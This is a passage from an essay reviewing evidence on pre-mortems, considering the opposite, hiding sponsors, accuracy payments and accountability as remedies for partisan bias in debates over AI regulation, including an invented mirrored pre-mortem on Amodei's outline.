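Collins reports in *The premortem* that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess how good the reasons were. A committee that would otherwise have thought of ten ways for a law to fail might think of thirteen in a pre-mortem, but the extra three could all be implausible.

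The researchers also found that treating the event as certain changed people's explanations a lot, while placing it in the past instead of the future made little difference. So the important part of Klein's second step is that the leader states the failure as a fact.

The mistake has grown as others have repeated it. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a paper on helping clinic patients stop smoking, describes the result as a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. That is a stronger claim than Klein's, and the 1989 experiments did not test it.

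### What the trials measured

Later researchers have measured people's confidence, the reasons they give and, occasionally, what they do next. The evidence is best for confidence.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to evaluate a plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The five conditions were a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons alone, a general critique, and no exercise (Dickinson, 2018, *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*). According to Collins, the pre-mortem lowered students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing cons alone or pros and cons. When the students then proposed solutions, their confidence rose again, most of all among those who had done the pre-mortem.

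Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan for handling a security breach. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. The effect was large by the usual standards (0.81 standard deviations). In a second experiment, 43 students did a pre-mortem either alone or in a group, with no difference found between the two. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the result suggests that someone working alone can benefit too.

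Lowering people's confidence makes them more accurate only if they were overconfident. Suppose an advocate is 70% sure that mandatory testing would prevent serious incidents, and the evidence supports exactly that figure. If a pre-mortem lowers her confidence to 50%, she becomes less accurate. None of these experiments could show whether participants became less accurate in this way, because nobody knew how well the plans would have worked.

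Two trials with professionals measured both the number and the quality of the reasons people gave. Dickinson describes a 2009 study of 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, in which a pre-mortem produced more and better ideas about possible fraud than brainstorming did. In a later study, Gallop and colleagues recruited 101 experienced managers and engineers from government and the defense industry. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. According to Collins, a panel scored their answers without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the rare, serious risks that the engineers on the real project had missed.

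That is the most encouraging result for people who draft rules, but the 101 participants made up only about 20 teams, and judging a torpedo fuse doesn't put engineers' friendships at risk.

There is much less evidence that pre-mortems improve what people do. In one set of field exercises, teams drawn from 52 Army cadets committed fewer fouls with a pre-mortem than with their normal planning method. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The pre-mortem lowered confidence, but people who did one did no more than the others to improve their results.

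Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) quotes Daniel Kahneman, who admired the method, as guessing that a pre-mortem on a plan about to be adopted usually won't cause anyone to abandon it, but will lead to small changes that everyone recognizes as improvements. If so, a pre-mortem can help improve the text of an AI rule, but it is a poor way to decide whether to have the rule.

### A mirrored pre-mortem on Amodei's outline

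To see how the exercise might work in the AI dispute, imagine that both camps do it on the same day, in separate rooms. This is an invented illustration, and the failures in it are possibilities, not forecasts. The advocates hear that it is December 2029, that Congress turned Amodei's outline into law in 2027, and that the law has failed badly. They might write:

| Why the law failed | Early sign | Change to the text |
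|---|---|---|
| Companies made many small upgrades, none large enough to start the 60-to-90-day wait | A company's newest model far outperforms its model from a year earlier, but no wait has begun | Compare each model with the one that last started a wait |
| The agency could not hire enough experts and approved nearly everything | Testers leave for AI companies, and reviews take days instead of weeks | Charge companies a fee and use it to pay testers competitive salaries |
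| An administration blocked models from companies it disliked | Similar models get different rulings | Require published reasons and let companies appeal to a court within 30 days |
| Companies sat out each wait and learned nothing, while patients waited longer for new treatments | Companies' reports on the waits describe no new safety problems | End the wait after three years unless Congress renews it |

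The critics hear that Congress rejected the outline in 2027 and that this proved a disaster. They may object that they have no plan to examine, but blocking a law is a plan, and it can fail too. Their list might look like this:

| Why blocking the law was a disaster | Early sign | Change that would make the law acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system built its successor in a few weeks, and nobody found a dangerous flaw in time | AI does most of the research on each new model | Start the wait only when AI does more than a set share of that research |
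| A company's staff knew about the danger, but the government did not | Journalists learn about incidents from leaks | Keep the duty to disclose serious incidents, even if Congress drops the rest |
| After the disaster, Congress rushed through a law that let an agency shut down any AI project | Politicians propose harsher bills after each smaller incident | Create a narrow power to block models now, with published reasons and a court appeal within 30 days |
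| Victims could not prove in court which model had harmed them | Lawsuits over smaller harms collapse for lack of records | Make companies keep records of their tests and incidents |

Both groups arrived at the same court appeal, the advocates because they imagined a government abusing the law and the critics because they imagined a panic. Neither had to concede anything about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The last row of each list is probably the hardest to accept, because advocates have to admit that the wait might achieve nothing, and critics who prefer lawsuits to regulation have to imagine the lawsuits failing.

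### Comfortable failures

A group of like-minded people could also complete a pre-mortem without learning anything. Advocates could write that lobbyists had weakened the law, which would mean it should have been stricter. Critics could write that the disaster began in China, where no American law applied. Either explanation might be true, but neither would make its writers reconsider their views.

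Gandhi's studies suggest that this is a real danger. People who did a pre-mortem blamed more of the result on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than people who imagined doing well. Gandhi calls this a bias. Luck does decide many basketball games, so some of those answers may have been correct, but the person can't act on them. By 2022, according to McDermott, Klein had added a step in which each member writes down what she could do herself, which ought to help.

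A facilitator could also accept a cause of failure only if it would make the group change something it likes about its own position. Or the two camps could swap lists and each add two failures to the other's. This would involve the opposing camp again, but for an afternoon instead of a year.

A dissenter from one's own side may weaken the impression that everyone on that side agrees, without changing anyone's mind. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue with an AI chatbot that was randomly assigned a party and an opinion. People whose chatbot belonged to their own party but disagreed with them felt less warmly toward the party afterward, but did not change their own position on the issue. A month later, most effects had vanished, but these people still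 saw their party as further from their own view.

Asking people for too many ways a plan could fail can backfire. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked students to list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure before an exam. The students were influenced by how easily the thoughts came as well as by their content, so listing 12 thoughts about failure affected them much as listing 3 thoughts about success did. People seem to reason that if failures are hard to think of, failure must be unlikely. Klein asks for every reason people can think of, and a leader who follows him should probably let them stop when they run out.

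A written list can also help opponents. Miller and Rosenblum used the exercise many times on American defense strategies. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (2017), they warn that rivals inside the government may cite the results as proof that a strategy is flawed, that someone may leak them to the press or Congress, and that participants can use the exercise to water a plan down. They therefore ran theirs quietly, with people they trusted and no written record. Opponents of an AI law could likewise use an advocate's list of four ways it might fail to lobby against it. If the camps exchanged lists, each would at least have a document that the other would not want published.

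### Considering the opposite

In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston reran the death penalty experiment with new instructions. Students asked to be as objective and unbiased as possible still favored the study that agreed with them. The researchers asked others to consider at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite result, and this largely removed the bias. In a second experiment, on how people test their guesses about someone's personality, drawing attention to the opposite possibility again worked better than telling people to be fair.

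A general instruction to be fair probably fails because people already think they are being fair, as research on the bias blind spot suggests. Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight bias* describes a similar failure. Participants in an experiment judged whether a city had been negligent in not guarding against a flood. Among those who knew that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent, compared with 24% of those who knew only what the city had known beforehand. A third group knew about the flood and was warned to avoid hindsight bias, but 56% of them still found the city negligent.

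Imagining the opposite result gives people a specific way to check their objections. An advocate reading that METR found a model safe could ask whether she would complain about the small number of tests if METR had found the model dangerous. If not, the number of tests is not her real objection. She may still trust the finding less than a critic does because it conflicts with other things she has good reason to believe, but she should then give that reason instead of blaming the method.

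Results from medicine are less encouraging. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites research in which imagining any alternative outcome helped about as much as imagining the opposite, but finds little evidence that the technique improves doctors' reasoning. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, generating alternative diagnoses did not make students' final diagnoses more accurate. Students who do not know the right diagnosis cannot find it by listing alternatives. Forecasting what an AI system will do in 2030 is closer to diagnosis than to grading a study, so considering the opposite should help people most when they have a report to evaluate.

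### Warnings and hidden sponsors

Telling people that they are biased rarely convinces them, but a warning about a specific mistake may work better. Ferrari (2026) tested such a warning in *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?*, a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the design before the results existed. In the study, 798 American adults who identified with a party gave their opinions on eight policies, four familiar, such as the minimum wage, and four obscure, such as electronic filing for government agencies.

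For each policy, participants were randomly assigned to read that Democrats in Congress supported it and Republicans opposed it, that the reverse was true, or nothing about the parties. Some also read a warning that politicians in both parties sometimes back policies that many of their own voters would reject after careful thought.

When Democrats read that Republicans in Congress supported a policy, their support fell by 20 percentage points. The warning reduced that fall by 6 points, with a margin of error of 7 points either way. Among Republicans who read the same thing, Ferrari reports that the warning cut the effect of the party label by 13.8 points. But his statistical table appears to measure Republicans relative to Democrats, in which case the cut was about 8 points from an effect of about 10. Either way, the warning removed much of the label's influence on Republicans. It made no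 detectable difference to members of either party when Democrats supported the policy, and Ferrari could not explain why.

People who had read the warning became less confident that a party's support shows what a policy contains, but many of them still followed their party.

Removing the label would avoid the problem. In Ferrari's comparison group, which saw no mention of a party, about 85% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported the policies on average, a gap of 24 points. The gap was about 50 points when the policies were labeled as supported by Democrats. When the same policies were labeled as supported by Republicans, Republican voters were more likely than Democratic voters to support them. On some of the obscure policies, the label changed which party's voters had a majority in favor.

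A legislative aide or a think tank could copy this by giving reviewers a summary of a bill without its sponsor's name. This would probably no longer work for Amodei's outline, since most people who follow AI policy would recognize the 60-to-90-day wait. It should work better for the dozens of state bills that few people have heard of.

A sponsor's name is also useful, because a reader who knows who wrote a summary knows which omissions to look for. The reviewer should probably learn the name, but only after she has written down her judgment, since Little and Nunnari found that a party's endorsement sways people just as much when it comes last.

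### Paying for correct answers

In 2015 two teams of political scientists published experiments that paid Americans for accurate answers to factual questions on which the parties usually disagree. John Bullock and colleagues found that small payments reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by more than half, and by about four-fifths when they also paid a smaller amount to people who admitted they did not know. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna asked about the state of the economy and found that payments cut partisan bias roughly in half.

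Paying survey respondents a dollar or two for a correct answer gives them no new information about, say, the unemployment rate. If the payment changes someone's answer, she either knew better already or had doubts that she was not going to mention. Much of what looks like partisan belief in surveys is therefore cheering for one's own side. The same may be true of some public statements about AI rules, but nobody has tested this by paying advocates and critics for accurate answers.

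Paying people for accuracy does less to reduce sincere bias. Thaler found bias even though people were paid to be accurate, and larger rewards did not make Americans take more advice from the other party's supporters.

Forecasting organizations reward accuracy with a scoring rule, which is a formula that makes honesty the best policy. A simple version with a $100 prize counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

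payment = $100 × [1 − (outcome − forecast)²]

Someone who believes the chance is *q* but reports *p* loses, on average, $100 × (*p* − *q*)² compared with reporting *q*, so she does best by reporting exactly what she believes. For example, an advocate who thinks there is a 60% chance that outside testers will find a serious problem in the next frontier model earns the most, on average, by reporting 60%.

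| Forecast she gives | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 60% | $0 |
| 65% | $0.25 |
| 70% | $1 |
| 90% | $9 |

The rule's penalty is large for wild exaggeration but very small for a slant of 5 to 10 points, which is about the size the better-controlled experiments found. If she has convinced herself that 70% is right, she doesn't know she is losing the dollar.

Public scores over many forecasts could still teach people about their own slant, if the outcomes are known soon enough. For example, a think tank could score its analysts' forecasts of how many models an agency will delay in its first year, but a score for their estimates of extinction risk by 2100 would come too late to help them. Legislators are the hardest people to reach this way, because nobody can properly pay them for their opinions, and voters and donors already reward them for taking the side those groups favor.

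### Explaining oneself to an unknown audience

In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability and concluded that having to justify a decision makes people more careful only under narrow conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, and they must not know what the audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more concerned with how they reached their conclusion than with what it was.

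People who know what their audience thinks tend to drift toward its view, while people who have already committed to a position look for better ways to defend it. This fits the Danish experiment in which having to justify an answer made citizens less biased but city councillors more biased.

Most accountability in AI policy is unhelpful because people know whom they are answering to. A witness at a hearing knows which party called her, and a think tank's analyst knows who funds it. A think tank could do better by telling an analyst, before she reads the bill, that she will have to explain her method to two reviewers chosen at random from a list that includes both safety advocates and critics. She would learn their names only after finishing the draft.

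### Which remedy suits whom

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they reduce the influence of a group or a preferred conclusion on people's judgments. The order is a judgment, and someone more concerned with overconfidence would rank the pre-mortem much higher.

| Remedy | Evidence | Legislature | Think tank | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the sponsor | Strong: in randomized experiments, party labels greatly changed support for the same policies | Possible for staff, hard for members | Easy | Needs someone else to remove the names |
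| Pay for correct answers | Strong on what people say, weak on what they believe | Not for members | Easy for short-term forecasts | Possible, by betting with an opponent |
| Explain the reasoning to an unknown audience | Fairly strong, under narrow conditions | Hard, because members know their audience | Possible with reviewers drawn by lot | Hard to do alone |
| Consider the opposite | Moderate: it worked for students reading studies, but not for diagnosis | Easy for staff | Easy | Easiest of all |
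| Warn about party labels | Limited: one good experiment, in which the warning worked for one of two labels | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Pre-mortem | Good on confidence and number of reasons, none on political bias | Only in private | Easy | Possible |

In a legislature, staff are the best people to use these methods, since members have public positions to defend. Committee staff could write the summary without the sponsor's name and run the pre-mortem before members commit themselves. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so its staff can keep a list of a bill's weaknesses private. Many state legislatures are subject to public-records laws, so their staff may prefer to follow Miller and Rosenblum and write nothing down.

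A think tank can use all six, but it also has the most reason not to, because its donors usually expect a particular kind of answer. If it wanted the other camp to believe it, it could publish its analysts' forecasts and scores. An individual reader has fewer options, but she can imagine on her own that a report had reached the opposite conclusion, which takes about a minute.
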